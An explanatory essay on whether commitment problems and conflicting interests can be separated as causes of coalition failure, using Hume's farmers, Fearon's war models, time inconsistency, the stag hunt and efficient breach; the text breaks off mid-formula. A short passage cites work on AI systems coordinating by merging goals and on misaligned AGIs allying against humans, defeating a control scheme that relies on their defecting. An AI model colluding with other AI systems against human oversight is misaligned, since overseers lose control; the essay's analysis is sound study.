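# Why commitment problems and conflicting interests cannot be cleanly separated as causes of coalition failure

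## What is a commitment problem, and what is a conflict of interest?

A coalition is a group of parties, such as people, firms or states, that act together because they expect to do better that way than alone. Coalitions often fail, and economists and political scientists tend to attribute the failures either to a conflict of interest, meaning that the members wanted different things, or to a commitment problem, meaning that every member wanted the deal but nobody could count on the rest to keep it. These sound like alternative explanations, and people often treat them that way when they ask why alliances, cartels or partnerships failed.

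### Two farmers and two harvests

David Hume gives a classic example of a commitment problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours grow corn. One field ripens today and the other tomorrow, and both men would profit from working the two fields together. But they feel no kindness for each other, and each knows this. The man whose corn ripens tomorrow would have to work first, and he doesn't expect his neighbour to repay him. So he doesn't help. The next day his neighbour doesn't help him either, and both men lose their harvests because neither could trust the other.

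Hume gave no figures, but invented ones make the structure clearer. Suppose a harvest is worth 10 to its owner if two men bring it in and nothing otherwise, and a day's work in someone else's field lowers the worker's payoff by 2. The early farmer is the man whose corn ripens first, and the late farmer is his neighbour.

| What happens | Early farmer | Late farmer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 0 | 0 |
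| Both help | 8 | 8 |
| Late farmer helps, early farmer does not repay | 10 | −2 |

The joint gain is how much more the parties together can get with a deal than without one, here 16. The temptation is what a member gains at the moment of choice by breaking the deal instead of keeping it, before any penalty. For the early farmer, whose corn is already in the barn, the temptation is 10 minus 8, or 2. The late farmer can foresee this, so he never helps with the early harvest. A temptation of 2 is enough to prevent a joint gain of 16, and it would still be enough if the harvests were worth ten times as much.

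The farmers lack enforcement, meaning anything outside their goodwill that makes breaking the deal impossible or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. A court could provide it by fining the early farmer 3 for staying at home, since he would then end up with 7 instead of the 8 he gets by repaying the help. Hume had less formal remedies in mind. He thought it hopeless to cure people of selfishness, but he thought they could learn to serve their own interests indirectly. If the neighbours will need each other again next year, the early farmer has a reason to repay, because saving himself a day's work now may lose him every later harvest. On Hume's account a promise works in a similar way, because the speaker accepts that nobody will trust him again if he breaks it. A deal that each party keeps out of self-interest, with no outside enforcer, is called a self-enforcing agreement.

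The farmers' partnership is a coalition of two, and it fails by never forming. A coalition also fails if it breaks up, or if a member betrays it, while all its members could still benefit or wrongly think they could. If the late farmer had taken the risk and worked the first day, the result would have been a betrayal instead of two idle days. Both outcomes arise from the same payoff structure, but only the betrayal leaves someone with a grievance to record. Neighbours who bring in both harvests and then end their partnership have not failed, because they have no joint gain left to lose.

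### Commitment problems

The modern definition of a commitment problem comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, notes that fighting causes losses on both sides. If two states could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could avoid those losses by agreeing on that result beforehand. One reason he gives for why they still fight is the commitment problem, a situation in which "mutually preferable bargains are unattainable" because at least one state would have an incentive to go back on the terms.

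Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself. Both would rather agree to leave each other alone than have a gunfight in which either might die, but without a sheriff neither can make a believable promise to keep the bargain. Hume's remedy of repeated dealings does not help them. The early farmer behaves well this year because the late farmer can refuse to help next year, but a gunslinger who has been killed cannot punish his killer later.

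Fearon turns the story into a simple model. Two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in total. Whichever state attacks first has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, and each state loses 0.1 by fighting. Attacking first is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so each state will keep the peace only if its share is larger than 0.6. No division of 1 can give both of them that much. Yet an equal split, worth 0.5 to each, would leave both better off than a war in which they attack at the same moment with even chances, worth 0.4 to each. If each state instead loses 0.25 by fighting, attacking first is worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 from an equal split, so the equal split becomes a self-enforcing agreement.

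In general, no peaceful division enforces itself when

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

where p_f is A's chance of winning if A attacks first, p_s is A's chance if B attacks first, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to each side. The left-hand side measures the advantage of striking first. Fearon doubts that many wars began in quite this way, pointing out that the European powers had lived at peace with the same military technology until July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage shrinks the set of workable deals and so makes other causes of war more dangerous.

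In this model, no state hides its motives or changes its preferences. The states understand each other and still cannot trust each other. Fearon makes the same point about a declining state that fights a rising one before it is too late, and he traces the lack of trust to "a structure of preferences and opportunities". His explanation therefore includes the states' preferences as well as the absence of anyone to enforce agreements.

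According to Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), states with no government above them may be unable to commit themselves to carrying out an agreement, and they "may also have incentives to renege on it". These are separate conditions. The ability to commit depends on whether courts or other means of enforcement exist. An incentive to renege depends on what a party would gain by breaking its word, so it already concerns that party's interests. For example, a farmer whose crop ripens first may ask a neighbour for help and promise to help with the neighbour's harvest later. If he cannot bind himself but would happily repay the favour, a neighbour who knows him has no reason to worry. The neighbour also has no reason to worry if the farmer wants to cheat but a strict and well-informed magistrate would hold him to his promise. The arrangement fails only if the farmer both cannot bind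 himself and has an incentive to cheat.

Powell also warns against using the term as a "catch-all label". If the cases under it have nothing in common except that the parties could not bind themselves, calling them commitment problems does not help explain them. Fearon accepts a related criticism of his own account, that the absence of a world government is a constant and so cannot explain why one bargain collapses and another survives. He looks instead to factors that vary, such as how fast power is shifting and how the costs of war compare with the stakes. In his models, these determine whether a state has an incentive to renege.

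### Conflicts of interest

Two parties have a conflict of interest when they rank the possible outcomes differently, so that what one would choose is worse for the other. Both farmers prefer mutual help to no help, but they disagree about the outcome in the last row of the table, which is the best for the early farmer and the worst for the late one. Because they agree about one comparison and disagree about another, it is not very informative to say that their interests agree or that they conflict.

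The definition is about outcomes, but people often use the word "interest" for a means of achieving them. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), Moravcsik reserves the word "preferences" for a state's ordering of the substantive results that international politics might produce, not for its strategies, tactics or policies. When a government declares an interest in containing a rival, its preference is for whatever it hopes containment will bring. Preferences in this sense do not depend on what other states are doing, while a sensible strategy usually does. Two governments can therefore disagree over what to do while wanting the same result.

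Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, calls the distinction between preferences over outcomes and preferences over actions useful but adds that it "should not be pushed too hard", because an outcome in one game may be a policy choice in a larger one. A full barn, for example, is an outcome of the harvest and also a means of getting through the winter. Powell also notes that in some situations the distinction makes no practical difference. His example is the prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Because neither player needs to predict the other's choice, anyone who knows how a player ranks the outcomes also knows how he ranks the actions. The early farmer is in much the same position on the second morning. His neighbour has already done the work, so if they will never deal with each other again,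 preferring 10 to 8 means preferring to stay in bed.

Whether the farmers' interests appear to conflict also depends on how finely an observer describes the outcomes. Someone who lists only "both harvests saved" and "both harvests lost" will report that the farmers want the same thing. Someone who also lists "one harvest saved, and the other man worked for nothing" will report a conflict, even though nothing about the farmers has changed.

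*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) defines cooperation in a way that presupposes conflict. Harmony exists when the policies each party pursues in its own interest, without regard for the others, already help the others reach their goals, so nobody has to adjust. The textbook case is the idealised competitive market, where each trader's pursuit of profit serves everyone else. If the policies get in each other's way, the parties may try to adjust them to each other's objectives, and they cooperate when these adjustments make the policies more compatible. If nobody tries, there is discord, in which governments see each other's policies as obstacles and hold each other responsible. Adjustment need not involve bargaining, since one government can move towards what another wants on its own.

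Keohane's main example is trade between friendly countries. Open trade gives consumers cheaper goods and producers larger markets, but some industries lose out as trade patterns shift, and they ask their governments for protection. Protection pushes the cost of adjusting onto industries abroad. Governments that would all gain overall from open trade therefore have to negotiate for it, even though a naive observer might expect harmony. Keohane concludes that "without the specter of conflict, there is no need to cooperate."

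The conclusion is partly true by definition, because Keohane excludes every case of harmony before he discusses cooperation. It also requires only that the parties' policies actually or potentially hinder one another, which is a looser condition than that the parties rank the final outcomes differently. Still, it has some force when applied to coalitions. Hume's farmers would need no agreement if they loved working in each other's fields. If partners need promises from each other, then on Keohane's account they had at least a potential conflict before anyone broke a promise. That conflict may or may not have caused the coalition's later failure.

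### The question about coalitions

People ask what share of past coalition failures came from commitment problems rather than from conflicting interests. The answer would be a proportion, such as 70 percent to 30, and to reach it a historian would have to assign each failure to one cause or the other, or divide the blame between them. It is not obvious how to classify the two lost harvests in Hume's example. The farmers have no security that a favour will be returned, which sounds like a commitment problem, but they also have no kindness for each other, which Hume mentions first.

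AI has made the question somewhat urgent. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), Leskelä considers a future with several powerful AI systems. She describes credible commitment as a key factor in bargaining, from trade to international conflict, and argues that having the option to bind oneself fundamentally changes the game. AI systems might be able to bind themselves in ways that people and states cannot. Their coalitions might then hold together where human ones did not, if most human coalitions failed because members couldn't make binding promises. But better promises would seem to help less if most failed because members wanted different things, and AI systems with different goals might fall out much as people do.

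It matters a good deal which of these is right. Wei Dai's post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AI systems will probably coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and becoming a single agent. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines as long as the law that kept the peace among the machines also protected human property. Dai replies that systems able to merge would not need such a law.

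One proposal for keeping AI under control depends on AI coalitions being fragile. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this proposal before arguing against it. AI systems whose goals differ from humanity's probably also have goals that differ from one another's, so their developers might arrange for each system to gain by defecting from the others and cooperating with humans. Each system would then be in the early farmer's position on the second morning, and the developers would be relying on it to defect, the equivalent of the farmer staying at home.

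## Can partners who want the same outcome have a commitment problem?

Hume's early farmer stays at home on the second morning because he counts only his own harvest and labour. Suppose each man cared about his neighbour's harvest and labour as much as his own, so that both valued an outcome at the sum of the two figures in its row of the table. Mutual help would be worth 16 to each, idleness would be worth 0, and the outcome in which the late farmer works for nothing would be worth 8. On the second morning the early farmer would compare 16 with 8 and go out to help, without needing a binding promise.

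### The shared-payoff argument

The same reasoning covers any number of partners. Let a plan a* say what each member of a coalition will do in every situation that may arise, and let u(a) be the payoff from a plan a, with the same function u for every member. If member i does something else, a_i′, while the others keep to their part of the plan, a*_−i, the gain to i is

u(a_i′, a*_−i) − u(a*)

Since u is the same for everyone, this is also the gain to every other member, so nobody can gain by departing at the others' expense. If a* is the best plan available, the gain cannot be positive and nobody has a reason to depart. If it is not the best plan, somebody may well depart from it, but the others will welcome the change because they gain too.

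People usually break promises after circumstances have changed, so the argument also has to work over time. Suppose the plan leads with probability P to a situation in which a member could abandon it and raise the expected payoff by G. The members could have written that departure into the plan at the start, which would have made it worth P × G more, so the original plan was not the best one. A plan that is best at the outset therefore remains best in every situation it may lead to. This assumes that the members start with the same beliefs, learn the same things along the way and keep the same payoff function.

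So even if the partners cannot bind themselves, they don't meet Powell's second condition, an incentive to renege. Economists apply a similar pair of conditions to government policy. Money and Banking's *Time consistency* calls a policy time consistent if a future policymaker "lacks the opportunity or the incentive to renege".

Partners who rank every certain outcome alike can still disagree about gambles. Two business partners may both prefer a large win in court to a settlement, and a settlement to ruin, but disagree about whether to sue because only one of them would accept even odds of ruin. The argument requires a shared payoff, so they must rank gambles alike as well. Even then, they need some way to turn their separate opinions into a decision. Zeidel (2023), in work with Jeongbin Kim and Thomas Palfrey, combines game theory with the theory of collective choice to study games between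 teams whose members all receive the same payoff.

### A government that serves its citizens

The best-known challenge to the argument comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) assume that everyone agrees on a social objective and that the government pursues it knowing fully what its policies will do. They show that the government can still do badly by choosing the best policy at each moment.

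One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses are standing, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build any, people who foresee that it will build their houses anyway, and then the government builds the dams. Patents pose a similar problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it.

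The general argument needs only two periods. Let S be the social objective, x₁ and x₂ what private citizens do in each period, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policies. Citizens choose x₁ partly by looking ahead to π₂. A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given, and it chooses the policy at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left-hand side:

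(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This term measures how citizens' expectation of the later policy changes what they do earlier, and what that change is worth to society. By the second period the citizens have already acted, so the government has no reason to consider this effect. The government still considers the whole future, so, as Kydland and Prescott stress, it is not being short-sighted.

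This commitment problem appears to involve no conflict of interest, but economists have disagreed about that. Prescott, Chari and Kehoe (1988), in *Time Consistency and Policy*, trace the problem to conflict among the agents in the economy and contrast it with a team, where it would not arise. Matsuyama (1997) sees no conflict of interest in it. The Nobel committee's account of Kydland and Prescott's work, reproduced in the lecture notes *Dynamic (Time) Inconsistency*, is closer to Matsuyama's view. In that account, the result arises because policymakers face different constraints at different times, and it does not require their objectives to differ from those of citizens.

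A simplified version of the capital taxation model in *Sustainable Plans* (Chari and Kehoe, 1990), with invented figures, helps show where the disagreement lies. A country has 1,000 identical households. Each starts with 10, which it can keep or invest to get 20. Each household also does work worth 40. The government needs an average of 20 per household and can tax either capital or wages. A wage tax discourages work, so each unit of revenue from it costs households 1.5. The government wants only to make the average household as well off as possible, and it promises to take no more than 40 percent of anyone's capital. But it sets the taxes after the households have decided whether to invest.

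| What happens | Payoff to each household |
|---|---|
| All invest, and the government keeps its promise | 12 + 40 − 18 = 34 |
| All invest, and the government takes all the capital | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| Nobody invests | 10 + 40 − 30 = 20 |

If the households have invested, the government does best by breaking its promise and taking all the capital. This raises the full 20 per household without discouraging any work, and every household ends up with 40 instead of 34. At that point the government and all the citizens agree about what it should do, as one would expect from the shared-payoff argument.

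The problem arises earlier, when each household decides whether to invest. Suppose 999 households will invest and everyone expects the government to take the capital. If the last household keeps its 10, the government is 20 short and makes up the difference with a tiny wage tax that costs each household 0.03. The household that held back gets 49.97 instead of 40, and the other 999 lose about 30 between them. Every household faces the same choice, so they all hold back and end up with 20 each. They would all be better off if the government could bind itself to the 40 percent tax.

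Now suppose that each household cared about the average payoff, as the government does. A household that held back would reduce the average from 40 to 39.98, so every household would invest. The government would take all the capital, and each household would get 40 without needing any promise. Under a government that made a promise and kept it, each would get 34.

The households are identical, and the government wants what is best for all of them, but the households and the government do not share a payoff. In a version of their model that Chari and Kehoe write out as a game, each household's payoff depends on its own consumption and work, while the government's payoff is the sum of all the households' payoffs. The conflict is between one household and the rest. Matsuyama is right that the government and the typical citizen want the same thing, but Prescott and colleagues identify the conflict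 that makes the promise necessary.

Another of Chari and Kehoe's results supports this diagnosis. In their main model, nobody can see what an individual household has saved. If households could observe one another and cared enough about the future, they could reach the outcome that a government would achieve with taxes that discourage neither saving nor work. Each household would save everything it had, knowing that if even one held back, all would revert to the worst equilibrium from then on. This would solve the problem even though the government would be no better at keeping promises than before, which suggests that the underlying conflict is not between the households and their government.

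A government that expects to tax the same people again also has a reason to keep its word, as Hume's farmers do when they will need each other next year. In a numerical example of Chari and Kehoe's, the government has no reason to abandon the best plan it could have committed to, as long as it weights each period at least about a tenth as much as the one before.

Tesfatsion (1986), in *Time Inconsistency of Benevolent Government Economies*, presents a harder case, because her model has only one consumer, and the government maximises that consumer's utility. The two therefore have the same payoff function, yet the government may abandon its original plan. But the consumer represents a large population. She takes prices and policies as given and ignores how her own saving affects the government's budget, which makes sense for one household among millions but would be a strange mistake for a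 sole taxpayer.

Tesfatsion shows that the inconsistency disappears if the consumer takes into account every constraint on the government that her own choices affect. It also disappears if people respond only to present conditions, because promises about future policy then don't influence them. And if the government's initial plan achieves the best outcome that technology allows, later governments will carry it out. This is close to the conclusion of the shared-payoff argument, though Tesfatsion reaches it by different reasoning. She attributes the inconsistency to how the constraints on the government change as people act. That explanation is compatible with a conflict among households, because their private decisions change the constraints.

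The conflict is harder to see in Kydland and Prescott's main example, which concerns inflation. They assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. The government is therefore tempted to announce stable prices and then let them rise. People expect this, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A worker who shared the government's objective would accept a wage based on stable prices and be content to see prices rise. Workers ask for higher wages instead because each would bear the loss in the value of his own wage, while the benefit of lower unemployment would go to the country as a whole.

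### One person who changes their mind

The shared-payoff argument assumes that the payoff function stays the same over time. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and sail home. He knows that when he hears them he will want to steer towards them, which would kill him, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He needs this binding commitment to protect him from his own change in preferences.

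The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1956 that a commitment problem can arise without any outside temptation, simply from the way a person values the future. Suppose someone gives everything after today half the weight of what happens today. A job takes effort that she values at −6 on Tuesday and brings a benefit of 10 on Wednesday. On Monday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the job is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, and she plans to do it. On Tuesday, the effort has its full weight, so the job is worth 10/2 − 6 = −1, and she puts it off. On Monday, she would have agreed to a fine of 2 for not doing the job on Tuesday, and the fine would have made her do it.

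Kydland and Prescott's government also makes plans that it later wants to abandon. *Time consistent institutional design* describes the general problem as one in which the best choice for a given period depends on when it is assessed. But the government's objective never changes, whereas Ulysses's does. Before the song he would rather get home than reach the Sirens, and during it he would rather reach the Sirens.

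Whether this is a conflict of interest depends on whether the earlier and later Ulysses count as two parties. Decision theorists often treat them that way. According to Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, decision theory explains weakness of will as a conflict of incentives between "transient agents", each of whom exists only at one time. The present agent can influence later ones only by changing their incentives, as a fine does, or by removing some of their options, as a rope does. In *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, Gold proposes that a person can instead exercise willpower by reasoning as a member of a team made up of her successive selves. The Tuesday self would then ask what is best for the team and stop acting on the preference that set her against the Monday self.

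Still, it is a little artificial to say that a woman who puts off a job has wronged her earlier self. The two share a body and a bank account, and the earlier self can no longer object. Someone who finds this description unhelpful will say that she has a commitment problem but no one to be in conflict with. Both descriptions fit the facts, and choosing between them doesn't change what she does or whether a fine would help.

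For most coalitions, it matters less whether a partner whose preferences change is in conflict with his former self, because if the others' preferences stay the same, he is in conflict with them when he breaks the deal. A shift in power can also give a partner new reasons to break a deal without changing what he wants. The difficult case is a coalition whose members all change together. Imagine two friends who agree on Monday to do the job together and who both discount the future in the way described above. On Tuesday neither wants to do it. Their promises to each other are useless, because each is happy to release the other. A fine payable to an outsider would help them, even though neither has betrayed the other.

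*Time inconsistency in time-dependent team games* (1991) is also compatible with the shared-payoff argument, although its title suggests a counterexample. The paper is about open-loop Stackelberg games, in which a leader announces a whole schedule of actions at the start and the followers respond to it. A team's leader might want to revise the schedule if the team's payoff function changed with time, or if the original schedule was not the best one available. But as long as all the members have the same payoff function at the time of the revision, the leader cannot gain from it at the followers' expense.

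### The stag hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In the usual version of this game, called the stag hunt after a story by Rousseau, both hunters rank catching the stag together first. The first number in each cell below is the payoff to the hunter who chooses the row.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
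| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The hunters may nevertheless both hunt hares. Hunting stag is worth 4 to a hunter if his partner does the same and nothing otherwise, while a hare is worth 3 for certain, so he will hunt stag only if he is more than 75 percent sure that his partner will too. If both could bind themselves to hunt stag, they would be sure of each other and both would gain.

When two hunters who both want the stag fail to hunt it together, the failure is one of miscoordination, not commitment, because neither has an incentive to renege. If his partner hunts the stag, a hunter who leaves for a hare gets 3 instead of 4, so his temptation is −1. He leaves because he lacks assurance that his partner will stay. A hunter who can see his partner waiting in position for the stag takes up his own position, whereas Hume's early farmer stays at home even though he knows that his neighbour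 has done his part. The hunters had a good outcome open to them but acted on mistaken expectations of each other.

A binding promise also works differently here, because a hunter who is sure of his partner already wants to hunt the stag. The penalty for breaking the promise serves only to convince the partner that the hunter will keep it, and often telling the partner what he plans to do would work just as well.

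A hunter's stated plan is less reliable if he does better hunting hares while the other man is after the stag, perhaps because he then has all the hares to himself. Suppose this raises his payoff from 3 to 3.5. He would still rather hunt the stag with a partner, but he now wants the other man to choose the stag whatever he intends to do. He would say "I'm going for the stag" either way, so his partner learns little from hearing it.

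The stag hunt also involves some conflict of interest. The hunters agree about the best outcome, but if one catches a hare while the other gets nothing, each would rather be the one with the hare. Pooling the catch and splitting it equally removes this conflict. The hunters then get 4 each from the stag, 3 each from two hares, and 1.5 each if one hunts the stag and the other a hare. Their payoffs are now the same in every outcome, and each will hunt the stag if he is more than 37.5 percent sure that the other will. They are less likely to fail than before, but if each is convinced that the other will go after hares, both will still do the same.

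The shared-payoff argument rules out only failures in which one partner gains by betraying the others. Partners with one goal may still fail for other reasons, so they may need signals, meeting places and someone to say which plan they are following.

### Same goals, different beliefs

An engineer and a nurse both want to save as many lives as possible, and they don't care who gets the credit. The engineer thinks digging wells would save more lives, and the nurse thinks vaccination would. The engineer estimates that a year's work on wells saves 10 lives if both of them do it and 5 if only one does, while a year of vaccination saves 4 lives if both do it and 1 if only one does. The nurse's estimates are the same with the two projects swapped.

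They consider a deal to work together on wells this year and on vaccination next year. Each expects the deal to save 14 lives, compared with 12 if they spent both years working apart, each on their own preferred project, so both prefer the deal. But when the second year begins, the engineer expects to save 4 lives by keeping the agreement and 5 + 1 = 6 by going back to the wells and leaving the nurse to vaccinate alone. She is tempted to break her promise in order to save more lives, which is the goal they share. The nurse estimates that this would reduce the lives saved that year from 10 to 6. If he foresees it, he expects the deal to save only 4 + 6 = 10 lives, fewer than the 12 he expects from working apart, and he turns it down.

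This is a commitment problem in the full sense. Both parties prefer the deal, one of them would later expect to gain from breaking it, and a bond or a contract would solve the problem. Yet they rank the final outcomes identically, since both always prefer more lives saved to fewer. The shared-payoff argument fails here because people choose by expected payoffs, which depend on beliefs as well as goals.

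Partners can sometimes solve the problem by sharing evidence. If they disagree only because they have seen different evidence, neither has a reason to hide any of it, since a better decision benefits both. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. But people often start with different assumptions, so the engineer and the nurse might read all the same reports and still disagree about how many people the wells would save.

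One could say that the engineer and the nurse have a conflict of interest after all, because they rank the possible plans differently. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it gives up Moravcsik's distinction between preferences over results and preferences over policies. It also obscures the remedy, because better evidence might bring the engineer and the nurse into agreement, while no evidence would have persuaded Hume's farmer, whose corn ripened first, to help with his neighbour's harvest.

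### Two kings who both want Milan

In an anecdote that Kant retells, King Francis I of France says he is in perfect harmony with his rival, the Emperor Charles V, because they both want Milan.

The joke works because the two goals are the same only when each man states his own in the first person. "I rule Milan" describes one outcome when Francis says it and a different one when Charles does. Each wants to rule the city himself, so their preferences are directly opposed. If they took Milan together and agreed to share its revenues, whichever of them had his garrison inside the walls would be tempted to keep everything.

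Similarity between partners is therefore a poor guide to whether their interests agree. Two perfect copies of an agent, including copies of an AI system, might each want its own survival above all. Their goals would match word for word, but they would still fight over the last place in a lifeboat. They would not fight over it if both wanted at least one copy to survive, or wanted some project completed and did not mind who completed it. Like the kings, Chari and Kehoe's households have identical tastes, but each applies them to its own consumption.

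### Which definition leaves exceptions

Whether every commitment problem contains a conflict of interest depends on how broadly one defines a conflict. On the broadest definition, two parties are in conflict if they would rank the available plans differently, each by its own values and beliefs, at any point where one of them has to choose. A person before and after a change of preferences counts as two parties. On this definition, every commitment problem contains a conflict. If no two members of a coalition are in conflict, they all maximise the same expected payoff throughout, and none of them can gain by leaving the best plan. But this result is not very informative, because the definition already counts as a conflict every difference that could tempt someone to break a deal.

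A narrower definition of conflicting interests is closer to what people usually mean. It treats each person, firm or state as a single party over its whole life and compares only how the parties rank final outcomes, including gambles with known odds. This leaves two cases of a commitment problem without conflicting interests: parties whose preferences change over time without setting them against anyone else, and partners who share a goal but disagree about the facts. The benevolent government is not such a case because its citizens' interests conflict, nor are the two kings, because they want different outcomes. The stag hunt would be one only if "commitment problem" meant any situation in which a binding promise would help.

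## Can interests conflict without creating a commitment problem?

Parties with a commitment problem also have a conflict of interest, except for people whose preferences change and partners who disagree about the facts. But parties can have conflicting interests without a commitment problem. They may have no deal worth making, a deal that holds despite the conflict, or a deal that they would all do better to end.

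### No deal to break

Suppose two heirs are dividing an estate of fixed value, and each cares only about his own share. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so they never both prefer one division to another. They would therefore have no reason to sign a contract, even if a court would enforce it. *Measuring Conflict and Power in Strategic Settings* (Rossi 2009) describes games of this kind, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. With two players, an outcome that gives one her maximum gives the other her minimum.

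Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, offers a general test. A commitment problem exists if, for every equilibrium (an outcome the players could sustain without outside help), some other outcome would make at least one player better off and none worse off. No such outcome exists when the players' total payoff is fixed, so completely opposed interests rule out a commitment problem.

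Interests are rarely completely opposed, though, because both sides usually lose something by fighting. Even Francis and Charles could have avoided such losses by settling over Milan, and so could the heirs if a lawsuit would use up part of the estate. But a shared interest in settling doesn't mean they could trust each other to keep the settlement.

With three parties, a commitment problem can arise even if the total is fixed. Suppose three heirs have 12 to divide and any two can outvote the third. The first two agree to take 6 each. The third, who would get nothing, offers the first heir 7 and would keep 5. The first heir is then tempted to desert the second. The three heirs cannot all gain together, but any two can gain at the third's expense, and they may be unable to keep that gain.

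Parties may also fail to agree because no terms would suit them all. In *Efficient Breach*, Klass (2014) gives an example of a seller who makes goods for $8 a unit and a buyer who spends another $6 turning each one into a product that sells for $18. The buyer will therefore pay at most $12, and any price between $8 and $12 leaves both with a profit. If the goods had cost $13 to make from the start, no price would have worked. The two would still disagree about the price, but even perfect enforcement of contracts would not lead them to a deal. Their failure to trade would not be a coalition failure either, since no contract could have benefited both.

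A conflict over price can prevent a coalition that would benefit both sides, even when a court would enforce the contract and neither side doubts that the other would keep it. Suppose a good costs the seller $8, and the seller thinks the buyer is equally likely to be willing to pay at most $9 or at most $12. Asking for $9 guarantees a profit of $1, while asking for $12 yields $4 half the time, or $2 on average. The seller therefore asks for $12 and loses the sale half the time. The seller can't rely on a buyer's claim that $9 is the limit, because a buyer willing to pay $12 would say the same. Powell describes a similar trade-off between states. A more generous offer is more likely to prevent a war but leaves less for the state that makes it, so the best offer often carries some risk of war.

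### Deals that hold

Now suppose Klass's seller and buyer have settled on $10, which gives each a profit of $2 a unit. Before delivery another firm offers $11, and the seller cannot make enough for both. Selling to the second firm would bring the seller $3 instead of $2, while the first buyer would get nothing. Courts usually award expectation damages, meaning that a seller who breaks a contract must pay the buyer the profit the buyer would have made. After paying those damages of $2, the seller would have only $1 left, so it delivers the goods to the first buyer. It would still prefer to take the higher price and pay no damages, so the conflict of interest remains, but the damages prevent it from becoming a commitment problem.

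Some deals hold without a court because the parties disagree only about which deal to make. *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) mentions firms trying to agree on an industry standard. Suppose two firms would both profit from a common standard, but each prefers its own. With payoffs taken from one of Hausken's examples, the first firm gets 4 and the second gets 3 if both adopt the first firm's standard. They get 3 and 4 respectively if both adopt the second firm's standard, and 1 and 2 if each insists on its own. Once both have adopted the first firm's standard, the second firm has no reason to go back to its own, even though it would have preferred the other agreement, because its payoff would fall from 3 to 2.

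The firms may still fail to agree, because each may hold out hoping the other will give way. Better means of commitment would not necessarily help them. A firm that could publicly bind itself to its own standard would get its way if it moved first. If both bound themselves at the same time, they would be stuck with 1 and 2.

### When everyone gains from a break-up

Klass also considers what happens if the newcomer offers $13. It can afford this because it spends only $3 a unit on finishing the product, while the first buyer spends $6. The seller makes $5 a unit by selling to the newcomer and pays the first buyer $2 in damages, which is the profit the first buyer expected. That leaves the seller with $3, compared with $2 from honouring the contract. The newcomer makes $2. The seller has broken a promise and ended a partnership, but none of the three firms is worse off, and each unit now produces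 $7 of value instead of $4. Economists call this an efficient breach.

Bad news can have the same effect. If a fire raises the seller's costs from $8 to $11, the seller loses $1 a unit by delivering and $2 by paying damages, so it delivers. This is best for the two firms together, because the goods are worth $12 to the buyer. If costs rise to $13, the seller would lose $3 by delivering, so it pays the $2 instead. This is again best for the two firms together, because the goods would cost more to make than they are worth to anyone.

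Lawyers disagree about whether the seller has done anything wrong. In *Fault in American Contract Law*, Posner develops Judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea that a contract is an option to perform or pay. On this view, a seller who pays the damages has kept the bargain. Klass describes critics who reply that the seller promised goods, not a choice between goods and money, and has broken that promise even if the buyer is compensated. The disagreement affects whether one should call the break-up a betrayal, but it does not change the profits.

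Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, raise a different objection, calling the theory of efficient breach "vacuous" because other remedies share the advantage it claims for damages. Suppose the law let the first buyer insist on delivery. The seller would make $2 by delivering and $5 by selling to the newcomer, so it could offer the buyer anything between $2 and $3 to be released from the contract, and both would gain. The goods would go to the newcomer either way. If bargaining is easy and the parties know the facts, the choice of remedy affects only how they share the extra dollar. Markovits and Schwartz still favour damages, partly because a seller who can pay them does not have to renegotiate.

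If all the members of a coalition would gain from a break-up, they can agree to it without anyone breaking a promise, but they may still fail to agree. *Opportunistic Breach of Contract* (Parisi, Porat and Bix, 2024) describes an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues in which a party could cancel a contract only with the other's consent. Cancelling always raised the total payoff by the same amount. But people were less willing to negotiate with a partner who wanted to cancel for a profit than with one who wanted to avoid a loss, and when they did agree, they got a larger share of the gains from the profit-seekers. Some pairs kept contracts that both could have gained by ending.

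The argument depends on compensation. If Klass's seller could sell to the newcomer without paying damages, it would make an extra $3 and the first buyer would lose $2. The total would still rise, but a buyer who expected this might not sign the contract or might not prepare its factory for the goods. The parties would then have a commitment problem again.

### When a repeated coalition holds

Many coalitions have no court to rely on, but their members expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a member gets c in each period in which the coalition holds. By betraying the others it gets t in that period and suffers a penalty F. The coalition then collapses, and the member gets p in every later period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the member gives to the next period compared with the present one. If the others cooperate until somebody betrays them and never cooperate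 again afterwards, a loyal member gets

c + δc + δ²c + … = c/(1 − δ)

A member who betrays the others now gets

t − F + δp + δ²p + … = t − F + δp/(1 − δ)

Loyalty is at least as good as betrayal when

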